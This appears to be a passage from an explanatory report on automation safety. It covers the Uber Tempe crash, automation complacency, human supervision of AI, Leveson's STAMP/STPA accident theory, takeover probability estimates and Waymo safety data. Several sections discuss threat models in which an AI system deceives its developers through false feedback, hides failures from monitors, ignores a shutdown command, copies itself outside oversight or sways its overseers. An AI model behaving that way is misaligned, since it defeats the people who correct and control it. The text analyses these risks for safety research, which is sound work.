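| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar, about 350 feet ahead, and labels her a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Labels her an unknown object that is not moving | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and between predicting that she will stay still and that she will travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
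| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle directly in the car's path, finds it too late to steer around her, and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
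| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off when the driver takes the wheel | Starts to steer left, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never identified her as a person crossing the road. Every time it changed her label, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not tell which way she was going. It instead predicted her path from her current label, assuming that vehicles and bicycles usually travel along their lane and that unknown objects are stationary. Its designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to a pedestrian. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for people doing that, and its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

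Uber's engineers added the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when the wait began. After the delay, the software braked up to its permitted limit if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it slowed the car only gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe.

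The Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians. Uber had it turned off whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and had an obvious interest in the result. But when Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, re-created the crash with a dummy on a closed course, the factory system either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the car's speed.

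Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the software, but the tablet's data contradicted this. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software had warned her that it was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later. This time, the alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

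Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, but lacked experience in safety management.

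### Where should the analysis stop?

If the analysis covers only the last six seconds inside the car, Vasquez is the obvious culprit. She was looking towards a phone when she should have been watching the road. An analysis that goes back a few months also includes the engineers who programmed the car to delay braking and the managers who removed the second person from the car. A broader one also includes Arizona, which had no process for approving tests like Uber's, and the federal regulator, which asked companies only for voluntary safety reports.

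The street's design also contributed. The wide median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although there was no crosswalk there and signs prohibited crossing. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Herzberg had crossed illegally, with enough methamphetamine in her blood to have impaired her judgment.

The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. But it also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is inadequate monitoring of a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB noted that people tend to become more complacent as the machine gets better.

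The NTSB does not assign blame, which is a matter for the courts. Fortune (2019) reported that a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further. Her lawyers argued that Uber should share responsibility because it had not required a second employee in the car and had deactivated the emergency braking, according to IoT World Today's *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

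Vasquez bears some responsibility. She knew that Uber banned phones, and she put hers in place before she left the garage, so boredom on the road cannot be the whole explanation. Still, she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had recently rewarded her for good performance. Deciding what she deserved was the court's job. Safety engineers want to know what would prevent the next death, and dismissing her would have left another driver alone with the same software.

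After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds. It changed its radar frequency so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and stopped its own software from delaying braking or discarding an object's history. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Most of these changes would help even if the driver were no more conscientious than Vasquez.

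Joshua Brown died in Florida in 2016 when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a truck crossing the road. As Dobbe recounts, the NTSB acknowledged errors by both drivers, but it also found that the car's design had let Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla's own guidance warned against.

### How long can people pay attention?

Uber's rules let safety drivers drive continuously for up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break. Bainbridge thought no one could watch effectively for more than half an hour. In Cummings's simulator study, people's brain activity fell on average after about 20 minutes even though they were steering, and someone who only had to watch might have done worse. But in the interview where she described the study, Cummings did not say how far activity fell or whether people drove less well.

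Brain activity is an imperfect measure of attention. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* describes mixed results from head-worn sensors that use light to track blood oxygen in the brain. In several simulated drives of three to seven hours, brain activity rose as people tired. The seven-hour experiment in *Advancements in Fatigue Detection* also tested people's visual attention. They did worse on the test over the day as their oxygen levels rose, and the two changes were strongly linked in seven of the eight participants.

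A drop in brain activity after 20 minutes therefore does not by itself show that drivers have stopped paying attention. Performance is stronger evidence. In *Investigating Mental Workload Changes in a Long Duration Supervisory Control Task*, Boyer, Cummings and colleagues gave people a long, boring spell followed by a sudden burst of work. The least engaged showed a weaker brain response and did worse at a simulated missile-defence task.

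Banning distractions may not solve the problem. Cummings also had people supervise four simulated drones in four-hour shifts. Some did well despite being distracted nearly a third of the time, PsyPost reported, perhaps because the distractions kept them from getting too bored. Cummings said the question was whether people could pay enough attention "at the right time". A drone supervisor may be able to look away for a minute without causing harm, but five seconds was too long in Tempe.

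### Do drivers cause 94 percent of crashes?

Supporters of self-driving cars often cite a figure from the road-safety regulator NHTSA that human drivers cause 94 percent of accidents. Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that they take it out of context. NHTSA described the driver's error as "the last event in the crash causal chain" and warned readers not to interpret it as the cause. Poor lighting or bad road design might have contributed to the same crash. An analyst who treated the last event as the cause could blame the Tempe crash on driver error and leave out everything Uber did.

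Cummings is right that the figure does not show how many crashes automation would prevent. But the last event in a chain still matters. A car that never gets drunk or looks at a phone could avoid many crashes that also had other causes. The difficulty is that software makes mistakes of its own. Suppose that 94 of every 100 crashes end with a driver's error, and that self-driving cars would prevent 80 of those but cause 50 new ones. The total would then fall to 70, whereas someone who relied on the 94 percent figure might expect it to fall to six. (Apart from the 94, these numbers are invented.)

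Some safety officials do cite such figures. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the Tempe report that driver-error-related crashes "typically exceed 90 percent of all crashes", though he also criticised Uber's management and the federal regulator in that statement. The NTSB also told a Senate committee that the large majority of road deaths in 2018 could "be directly linked to human error". That wording allows for other causes, but it is easy to misread as blaming drivers alone.

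The 94 percent figure can also distort explanations of how machines behave. When phantom braking led to rear-end collisions, experts at first blamed the drivers behind for following too closely, and Cummings says they often cited the figure in support. That explanation became harder to defend as reports accumulated, including 758 complaints about two Tesla models.

### Can people supervise AI?

Many plans for making AI safe depend on a person being able to step in. Dobbe notes that the European Commission's 2021 proposed AI regulation emphasised human oversight. Critics he cites fear that the overseer will approve whatever the system does, and that front-line workers will be blamed for failures they could do little about. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's analysis to office work, where companies increasingly give the work to AI agents and have a person monitor them.

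Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, extended Bainbridge's list in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She argued that as AI becomes more capable and adaptive, people find it harder to understand how it works and where its limits are. The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it. She also thought AI was still not intelligent enough for many of the jobs people wanted it to do, which means that people have to catch its mistakes even though they are badly placed to see them.

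Evidence about how people supervise agents at work is still limited. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people used its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent nearly twice as often, so approving fewer steps may not be a sign of growing complacency. They may have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble, which could be a better use of their attention. But the interruption rate doesn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes people miss.

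All this gives Cummings and other sceptics good reason to concentrate on design. A company that relies on people to stay alert and make up for a bad system may be expecting more than they can do. But this human limitation also weakens one reason for doubting that AI could take over, that developers would notice a dangerous system and stop it. If people struggle to supervise a car on a familiar route, they may do much worse with a system that works faster than they do and understands the task better.

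The Uber software recorded every wrong label it gave Herzberg, and investigators used those records to work out what had happened. But an AI system capable of deception might hide its failures from the people watching it, so accidents with ordinary automation may make supervision look easier than it would be in a takeover scenario.

On the other hand, an AI agent may work for hours on something that a person can examine before anyone uses it, whereas a safety driver has only a second or two to react. Checking work can also be much easier than doing it, so someone who could not have written a program may still be able to test it. Bainbridge's "impossible task" is hardest where nobody can test the result or undo the action.

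Developers can also use software to monitor AI and call a person only when necessary. This requires less human attention, but it can fail when many systems need help at once. Suppose one person looks after 20 cars, each of which needs help 1% of the time. On average, 0.2 cars need help at any moment, which one person can easily manage. But if a power cut stops all 20 together, 19 have to wait. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power outage brought Waymo's cars to a halt. Cummings told Physics Today that they blocked the city's traffic while they waited for their remote operators. Automatic monitors also raise Bainbridge's old question of who will notice when the alarm is not working.

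This evidence means that a person watching a screen is weak protection against an AI system that seeks control. It doesn't show that a takeover is likely, because poor supervision does not make a system seek control. For failures too fast for an operator to handle, Bainbridge advised building reliable automatic protection or, if the stakes were too high, not building the process at all. Cummings takes a similar view of generative AI in weapons. People who fear a takeover would apply the same rule to AI systems that nobody knows how to control.

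## What does Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents imply for AI catastrophe?

STAMP, Leveson's accident model, implies that an AI catastrophe could happen without any part of the system breaking, and that precise estimates of its probability deserve little trust. It does not address whether an AI system would seek control, or whether people could stop it. Control is the central idea of STAMP, but Leveson uses the word more broadly than people who warn of losing control of AI. In her theory, a thermostat, a safety regulation and an insurance premium can all help to control a system.

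### How STAMP explains an accident

STAMP stands for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Most older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, so engineers study each component separately and then combine the results. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) compares this to weighing a complicated object piece by piece and adding up the weights. This works for weight because each piece weighs the same on its own as it does in the object, but safety does not add up this way, so studying components separately can miss the danger.

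Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a burst of spurious signals, as expected. The programmers had been told to make the software treat such signals as a landing, so it shut down the engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their specifications, but nobody had considered how they would interact.

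STAMP instead describes a system as a set of control loops, each with the same basic parts:

- The **controller** keeps a process within safe limits. It may be a person, a computer program, a company or a regulator.
- The **process model** is the controller's picture of what it is controlling, including its current state. A person's process model is usually called a mental model.
- A **control action** is a command or other step that the controller takes to influence the process.
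- **Feedback** is the information that comes back, which the controller needs to keep its process model accurate.

Accidents often happen because the process model is wrong. A military pilot who mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy may shoot it down with a missile that works perfectly.

These loops form a hierarchy. A pilot controls an aircraft, an airline controls its pilots through training and procedures, and a regulator controls the airline. Orders and rules go down, and reports come back up. An investigator can therefore look for the same kinds of problem in a government office as in a cockpit, such as a late report or someone with an outdated idea of what was going on.

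A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Braking a car illustrates them:

1. The controller does not take an action that safety requires. The driver fails to brake for a pedestrian.
2. The controller takes an action that is unsafe in the circumstances. The car brakes hard on an empty motorway with a truck close behind.
3. The controller acts too early or too late. The driver brakes after it is too late to stop.
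4. The controller stops too soon or continues too long. The driver lets go of the brake before the car has stopped.

STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, turns this into a procedure. Analysts first list unacceptable losses and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses in bad conditions. They then draw the control loops, check how each control action could be unsafe in each of the four ways, and work out what might cause that. They can do all this before anyone builds the system.

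### The Warsaw landing

In 1993 an Airbus A320 landing in Warsaw ran off the end of the runway and into a small hill. The aircraft had thrust reversers, which slow it after touchdown by directing engine thrust forwards. Using them in the air could be disastrous, so the software blocked them unless the aircraft had landed.

Leveson, in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, treats the pilots and the software as two controllers with conflicting process models:

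1. The aircraft landed, but its wheels were hydroplaning, or sliding on a film of water. Because of this and other factors, the feedback to the software indicated that the aircraft had not landed.
2. The software's process model therefore had the aircraft still in the air.
3. The pilots knew that they were on the ground and commanded reverse thrust.
4. The software ignored the command, as it was designed to do during flight.
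5. The aircraft did not slow down enough to stop on the runway.

This was an unsafe control action of the first kind, because the software did not turn on the reversers when safety required it. A more reliable computer would also have blocked them. To prevent a similar accident, engineers would have to give the software better evidence of a landing or let the pilots overrule it. But an override would bring back the danger of someone using the reversers in the air.

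Leveson uses the accident as a teaching example and does not name the "other factors". Her diagram shows how the software contributed, but not how much it mattered compared with the weather or how the crew flew the approach.

The Warsaw software overrode people who were right by following a sensible rule. The case is a warning against assuming that a dangerous AI system must be either malicious or broken. But the software had no goal of its own and could not resist the engineers who later changed it, while the takeover argument depends on a system that would resist such changes.

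STAMP can also describe an AI system that deceives its developers. Leveson's nuclear essay discusses Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme. The worm made the controller's process model show the centrifuges spinning more slowly than they were, so the controller kept speeding them up and they wore out early. She argues that the analysis is the same whether the false picture comes from an accident or an enemy. If an AI system deceived its developers about what it was doing, they would be like the centrifuge controller, giving reasonable commands based on false feedback.

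### Why Leveson distrusts probabilities

In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts estimate how often each part of a system will fail and combine the estimates into a probability for the whole. Leveson rejects the assumption that failures are independent, and she also objects that the method counts only failures. It would have made the Mars Polar Lander and the Warsaw A320 look safer than they were, because their dangerous behaviour was part of the design. Software does not wear out at random as a bearing does, and installing a second copy of a program does not protect against a design flaw, because both copies have it.

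Many engineers use a simpler tool, the risk matrix, a grid with severity on one side and likelihood on the other. *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* describes its use on the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessment rated a loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the helicopter had backup hardware and rigorously developed software. When Leveson and her colleagues applied STPA, they found realistic and fairly likely ways that all the failures dismissed as improbable could happen. The official assessment also rated a loss of external communications as unlikely, even though communication between the crew and other forces had broken down in a fatal friendly-fire accident in 1994.

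She also describes a naval vessel whose owners relied on the official assessment and ignored an STPA study of its positioning system. Within two months, the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson says the accident "sounds like" a scenario the study had identified, which is suggestive but weaker evidence than an investigation would provide.

Leveson says that two scientific evaluations of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), one in the 1980s and one in 2002, found that results varied by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If one team expected an accident every 100 years, another might expect one every 100,000 or even every million years.

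The later evaluation was a European project on chemical plants, which Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) summarised in *Assessment of uncertainties in risk analysis of chemical establishments*. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the project was meant to examine how risk analyses varied across Europe and how uncertainties affected their results. The chemical industry was mature, with familiar equipment and a long record of accidents.

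Leveson also says, "All accidents I have seen had a PRA that showed they could not happen." This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who studies accidents sees the assessments that preceded them and not the many that correctly predicted nothing would go wrong. Even a correct estimate of one in a million will sometimes precede an accident if there are enough systems. The disagreement between teams is harder to dismiss, because at most one of two very different estimates for the same plant can be right.

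### What happens to estimates of AI doom?

People who debate AI risk often give the chance of catastrophe as a percentage, called "p(doom)". Leveson's criticisms should apply even more strongly to these percentages than to risk estimates for chemical plants, because there is no record of AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered estimating the risk numerically but decided against it. Researchers have made numerical estimates for cyberattacks that use AI, because security experts have catalogued the steps of an attack and have decades of data. Loss of control has no agreed list of steps and no catastrophic precedent, and tests of whether AI systems are inclined to misbehave are still immature.

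An estimate of the chance of an AI takeover can depend heavily on guesses. Suppose a takeover requires five steps. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets an overall chance of 59%. Someone who gives each a 50% chance gets about 3%, and someone who gives each a 10% chance gets 0.001%. The highest answer is about 59,000 times the lowest. People can also easily forget that each step's chance assumes the earlier ones have happened. A system good enough to deceive its testers would probably also be better than average at evading the monitors, so the later steps should look more likely once the earlier ones have succeeded.

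These problems can mislead both sides. Drawing on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Leveson notes that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can think of a way it could happen. If nothing plausible comes to mind, they may decide that it is impossible. They also tend to overestimate the probability of dramatic events and underestimate that of slow, cumulative changes. People may therefore overestimate the risk of a sudden machine uprising, which is easy to picture from films, and underestimate the risk of a gradual handover of decisions to AI, which is harder to picture. A sceptic who says that nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone may be dismissing the risk because they cannot imagine how it would happen.

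Treating an unreliable estimate as zero would be a mistake. Leveson complains that potentially catastrophic events with a low estimated frequency get less attention than they deserve, especially when the estimates are so inaccurate. A government that refuses to estimate the probability of AI takeover still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and spending nothing makes sense only if the probability is very small or the money would not help. A rough percentage can also honestly express how worried someone is, as long as nobody mistakes it for a measured failure rate.

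Leveson's alternative is to look at how strong the available controls are. She suggests a ranking from one to four, with one the strongest. The AI examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from her:

| Rank | Type of control | Possible example for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The design eliminates the cause | The system has no connection to any weapon |
| 2 | The design makes the cause less likely or limits it | The system can run only a short list of approved commands |
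| 3 | Someone or something detects the problem and limits the damage | A monitor flags suspicious behaviour and staff shut the system down |
| 4 | Only training and procedures are available | The company tells staff to check the system's work |

This gives people with very different values of p(doom) something more concrete to argue about, such as whether a company is relying on the third and fourth types of control where it could have used the first. As Leveson acknowledges, the ranking is still based on the assumption that stronger controls make an accident less likely. A control that works on one AI model may fail on a more capable one, so the ranking would need to be rechecked whenever the model changed.

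### Leveson on nuclear war

Leveson does not appear to have said publicly whether she thinks AI could end humanity. Her essay on nuclear war shows how she approaches a loss on a similar scale, but it does not establish her view on AI takeover.

In the essay, she defines an accident as any undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss. Her examples of losses range from a company's damaged reputation to nuclear war. She gives conservative engineering most of the credit for preventing an accidental nuclear war so far. Designers used simple mechanical devices to prevent accidental detonation and kept software out of critical functions. She does not estimate how likely a nuclear war is.

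Her appendix describes one of the first uses of STPA on a real system, a 2005 study of how the US missile defence system could launch an interceptor by accident. The real design is secret, so the published version uses a fictional one.

In this version, the "Fire Enable" command makes a launcher ready to accept orders. The computer should send it only if an operator has authorised firing and the system is tracking an active target. Normally the software stops treating a target as active after a period without radar contact, after its predicted time of impact, or after a confirmed interception. But the analysts found that an operator could switch off all three rules. Old targets would then stay active indefinitely, and an operator who authorised firing by mistake would make the launcher ready when there was nothing to shoot at, even though every component had worked as intended.

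The analysts found this problem without an accidental launch to study or an estimate of how often one would happen. Researchers can therefore use STPA to study AI takeover even though no takeover has occurred. Using it does not show that a takeover is plausible, because analysts can list any loss that people consider unacceptable and must show separately how the system could cause it.

The essay describes AI as a technology that engineers cannot make trustworthy enough for nuclear command. Leveson wrote that rigorous development would mean "unassurable technologies like AI are prohibited". She expected this to remain true for the foreseeable future, even with better methods of analysis, and suspected that people wanted to use AI because it was "sexy". Her later slides nonetheless list extending STPA to machine learning as a subject of new research.

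Leveson's fear resembles Cummings's fear about language models in weapons. She drew no conclusion about AI takeover, though people worried about it might cite her insistence on excluding technology whose safety nobody can assure, and sceptics might cite her emphasis on bad engineering.

### What have other safety engineers said?

A member of a mailing list for safety engineers recommended the website of an AI safety researcher, which listed problems ranging from poisoned training data to keeping systems "under our control" and aligning a superintelligence with human values. Peter Ladkin, a system-safety specialist in Bielefeld, Germany, replied in *AI and safety* (2018) that nothing on the list was connected to harm to people, property or the environment, which is how safety engineers usually define safety problems, and asked, "I wonder, are they really talking about reliability?"

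Ladkin's complaint about the list is fair, because it did not say who would get hurt or how. But his suggestion does not fit every item, because a superintelligence that pursued the wrong goal with perfect consistency would be both extremely reliable and extremely dangerous. The distinction between reliability and safety is one of the better ways to explain why misalignment worries people. Ladkin was asking about a word, and he took no position in his message on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

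Similarly, Dobbe (2025) argued in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, confused safety with the reliability of AI models. He mentions loss of control only in passing. The report had grouped it with bias and unreliability as malfunctions that could cause "unintended" harm. Dobbe objected that once developers can foresee a malfunction, they are responsible for preventing it and should not leave ordinary users to spot the danger. His argument about who should prevent a loss of control applies whether the result would be a few deaths or human extinction.

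At least one group in the field has used STAMP to address extreme risk from AI. In a talk at MIT's STAMP workshop, *The role of the STAMP model in the emergence of AI perils*, Chatzimichailidou, Dokas and Guo (2024) proposed treating AI safety as a control problem. They said this matched the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which had listed loss of control among the most extreme risks. They wanted to develop tools to help regulators decide who was responsible for an AI system's actions.

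The match is partly just a shared word, "control". In STAMP, every accident involves inadequate control, even a car sliding off an icy road. The summit was concerned with AI systems that people could no longer direct or stop. STAMP covers that situation, but the shared word is no evidence that it will arise.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give a harsher judgment in *Unsafe at any AUC*, which draws heavily on Leveson's work. They write that concern about existential risk has developed "in ways that ignore the lessons of safety science". They reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself or from hypothetical future inventions, particularly when these questions distract from how risk arises in real systems. They think engineers should study AI together with the companies, incentives and people around it.

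Kroll and colleagues' point about studying the whole system follows from STAMP, but their rejection of hypothetical inventions does not. The Defense Department adopted system safety because it could not risk waiting for the first nuclear accident, and STPA's advocates recommend it partly because it can be used before a design exists. Kroll and colleagues could reasonably reply that missile engineers had a missile to analyse, while nobody can yet draw the control loops of a superintelligence. That would be a reason to expect a vague analysis, and that might change as companies build more capable systems.

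### Using STPA to study loss of control

AI governance researchers have begun to apply Leveson's method to the risk that some safety engineers dismiss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines an AI agent that might be working against its developer. It identifies possible causes of harm in the company, such as commercial pressure to delay a shutdown, as well as in the software. Mylius analysed the theft of company secrets, a far smaller loss than human extinction.

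Mylius argues that AI companies mostly identify hazards through workshops, discussions and expert forecasts, which makes it hard to know what they have missed. He answers the objection that STPA is too slow by citing a Google trial in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents. The trial suggests that STPA doesn't take too much staff time, but it dealt with keeping online services running, and a service outage is a much more familiar problem than a deceptive AI system.

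Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues go further in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025), stating explicitly that the losses in an analysis may include human extinction. They examine what could go wrong in each part of a simple control loop, in which a person controls a process that contains an AI system.

In one of their scenarios, the AI system has different goals from those its designers intended and its controller assumes. It obeys commands only when they do not interfere with its own goals. The controller has a false process model because the system has behaved well so far and given no sign of the difference. When the controller tries to switch it off, the command does not work. This is a simple version of the argument that AI could take over, explained in the same terms as the Warsaw landing.

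Barrett and colleagues also expect the third and fourth kinds of unsafe control action to be especially troublesome, because AI can act much faster than people. A correct order to stop can come too late to prevent the damage. Carlucci and colleagues found the same weakness when they applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company in 2026. They also found that published company policies name someone who can expand the use of an AI system early, but no one with the matching power to restrict it.

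They built their imaginary company from public documents, so they could not check whether real companies have these gaps. They also left out losses to society as a whole, arguing that mixing them with a company's own losses would make the analysis too vague to be useful. That choice is understandable, but it limits their study, like Mylius's, to an early stage of a possible catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues allow for extinction in principle, but their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats.

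STPA's results depend on who does the analysis, which is a version of the problem Leveson finds in PRA. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts, given the same documents, would probably draw different control loops and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which are supposed to make each judgment visible so that others can challenge it. That is an advantage over a single unexplained percentage. But a team's prior beliefs about AI takeover may still determine whether it finds many routes to takeover or stops at software bugs.

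A hazard analysis that found no problems would not settle whether a system is safe either. According to Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), a software engineer's account of a talk by Leveson, she said that hazard analysis "cannot prove that no problems exist" and that people who used it to prove their system safe were using it wrong. This poses a difficulty for AI companies that hope to use STPA in a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Mylius recommends STPA both for building safety cases and for finding gaps in existing ones. Leveson's warning is much more consistent with using it to find gaps than with using it to build a safety case.

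### Does the theory assume that people are in charge?

In STAMP's hierarchy, each level limits what the level below can do. A very capable AI system might gain influence over the levels above it, even while people remained formally in charge. It could alter the records that its monitors rely on, persuade the managers who set its limits, or sway the politicians who regulate the company. If it copied itself to computers elsewhere, some copies would be outside the control loops.

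Leveson's theory already accounts for deception to some extent. In her Stuxnet example, an attacker corrupts the feedback, and she says engineers should assume that enemies will get inside a system and design it so that these intruders can do no harm. Control loops also routinely include people, who can be deceptive too. Barrett and colleagues point out that a chief executive can control an organisation of thousands of people who collectively know far more than any one person.

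They concede that the comparison has limits. An AI system may be much faster than a human organisation and able to deceive on a much larger scale. A chief executive also has help from inside the organisation, since employees have different interests and some will report wrongdoing, but many copies of one AI system might not have different interests or report wrongdoing.

Related methods can have more trouble with an opponent. FRAM, one of the methods Carlucci and colleagues used alongside STPA, is a way to look for accidents that emerge from ordinary variation in people's work. It is based on the assumption that everyone is doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues note that an AI system that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid detection would violate that assumption.

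Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework can handle AGI or superintelligence. They ask what the point would be of drawing a control structure for a system that was impossible to control, and answer that the attempt might show designers that no adequate structure exists, in which case they should not build the system. That would be useful, but only if the designers recognised the problem in time. They would be relying on their own process model, which could be as wrong as the software's was in Warsaw.

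## How well has the evidence on unreliable AI held up?

Most of the failures Cummings described in 2023 were real, but some of the conclusions she drew from them have not held up. Waymo's driverless cars now crash much less often than human drivers on the same city streets, and AI has helped prove a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than a century. Yet some cars with simpler automation still hit pedestrian dummies, and the best language models still get some easy questions wrong.

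### The record in 2023

In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings linked automotive AI in the United States to at least 25 confirmed deaths and hundreds of injuries. That count combines driverless cars, such as Waymo's taxis, with driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake but need a driver to supervise them.

Around the end of 2024, Cummings told the podcast The Deep View that self-driving cars had killed nobody except the pedestrian in Tempe. She said that "Tesla is doing all the damage" because it made drivers overconfident by claiming its cars could drive themselves. By her account, nearly all the deaths involved driver assistance. Those deaths support her argument about overtrust but provide little evidence about self-driving cars.

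Her figures on phantom braking also came mostly from driver assistance. Besides the 758 complaints that the regulator NHTSA had received about Teslas, she cited a German newspaper's report of 1,500 complaints about braking and 2,400 about sudden acceleration. Complaints can reveal a problem that engineers did not expect, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many drivers had the same experience without complaining, or how many miles they all drove.

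She listed several incidents involving driverless vehicles. A Pony.ai car hit a sign, a TuSimple truck hit a concrete barrier, and Cruise taxis were in the two collisions she used to illustrate poor judgment and outdated training. Cruise cars had also driven over fallen power lines and through scenes where firefighters were working.

About two months after her article came out, Cruise had a much worse accident. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up under a Cruise taxi. The taxi then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet as it drove to the curb. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), Cruise paid the victim about $10 million, and California regulators fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about what happened. General Motors, which owned Cruise, closed it in December 2024. Pulling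 over after a collision is usually sensible, so in Leveson's terms this looks like an unsafe action caused by a wrong process model.

### Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

By June 2026, cars from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, by far the most of any company that publishes its mileage. Waymo reports that, compared with human drivers covering the same distance on surface streets in the same cities, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

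Waymo's own researchers developed these comparisons, and peer-reviewed journals have published their methods and earlier results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems, summarises two of the papers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

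Waymo has an interest in the result despite peer review, but outsiders can check much of the work. The crash counts come from federally required reports, and Waymo publishes the data behind its calculations. Outsiders can also inspect the adjustments. For example, Waymo raises the human crash rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly 75%.

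The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, has made an independent comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA, which collects them mainly to identify defects and recalls. The reports from July 2021 to December 2024 described 977 separate incidents, some of them trivial, such as when the arm of a parking gate came down on a car.

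The researchers excluded incidents that were not crashes, that happened off public roads or that involved a car under manual control. They then read the descriptions of the other 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Phoenix, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers, but in San Francisco it was only 35% lower. In Austin it was 3% higher, although Waymo had only two crashes there.

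Deciding which crashes someone would report is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues included every uncertain case in Waymo's count. They had to rely on Waymo for its mileage. They also note that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. This helps explain the fall in injuries but not the fall in crashes.

The human drivers in the comparison included drunk, distracted and aggressive ones, so a driverless car could be safer than the average driver and still be worse than a careful, sober one. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The result applies only to Waymo, because other companies release little or no information about their mileage.

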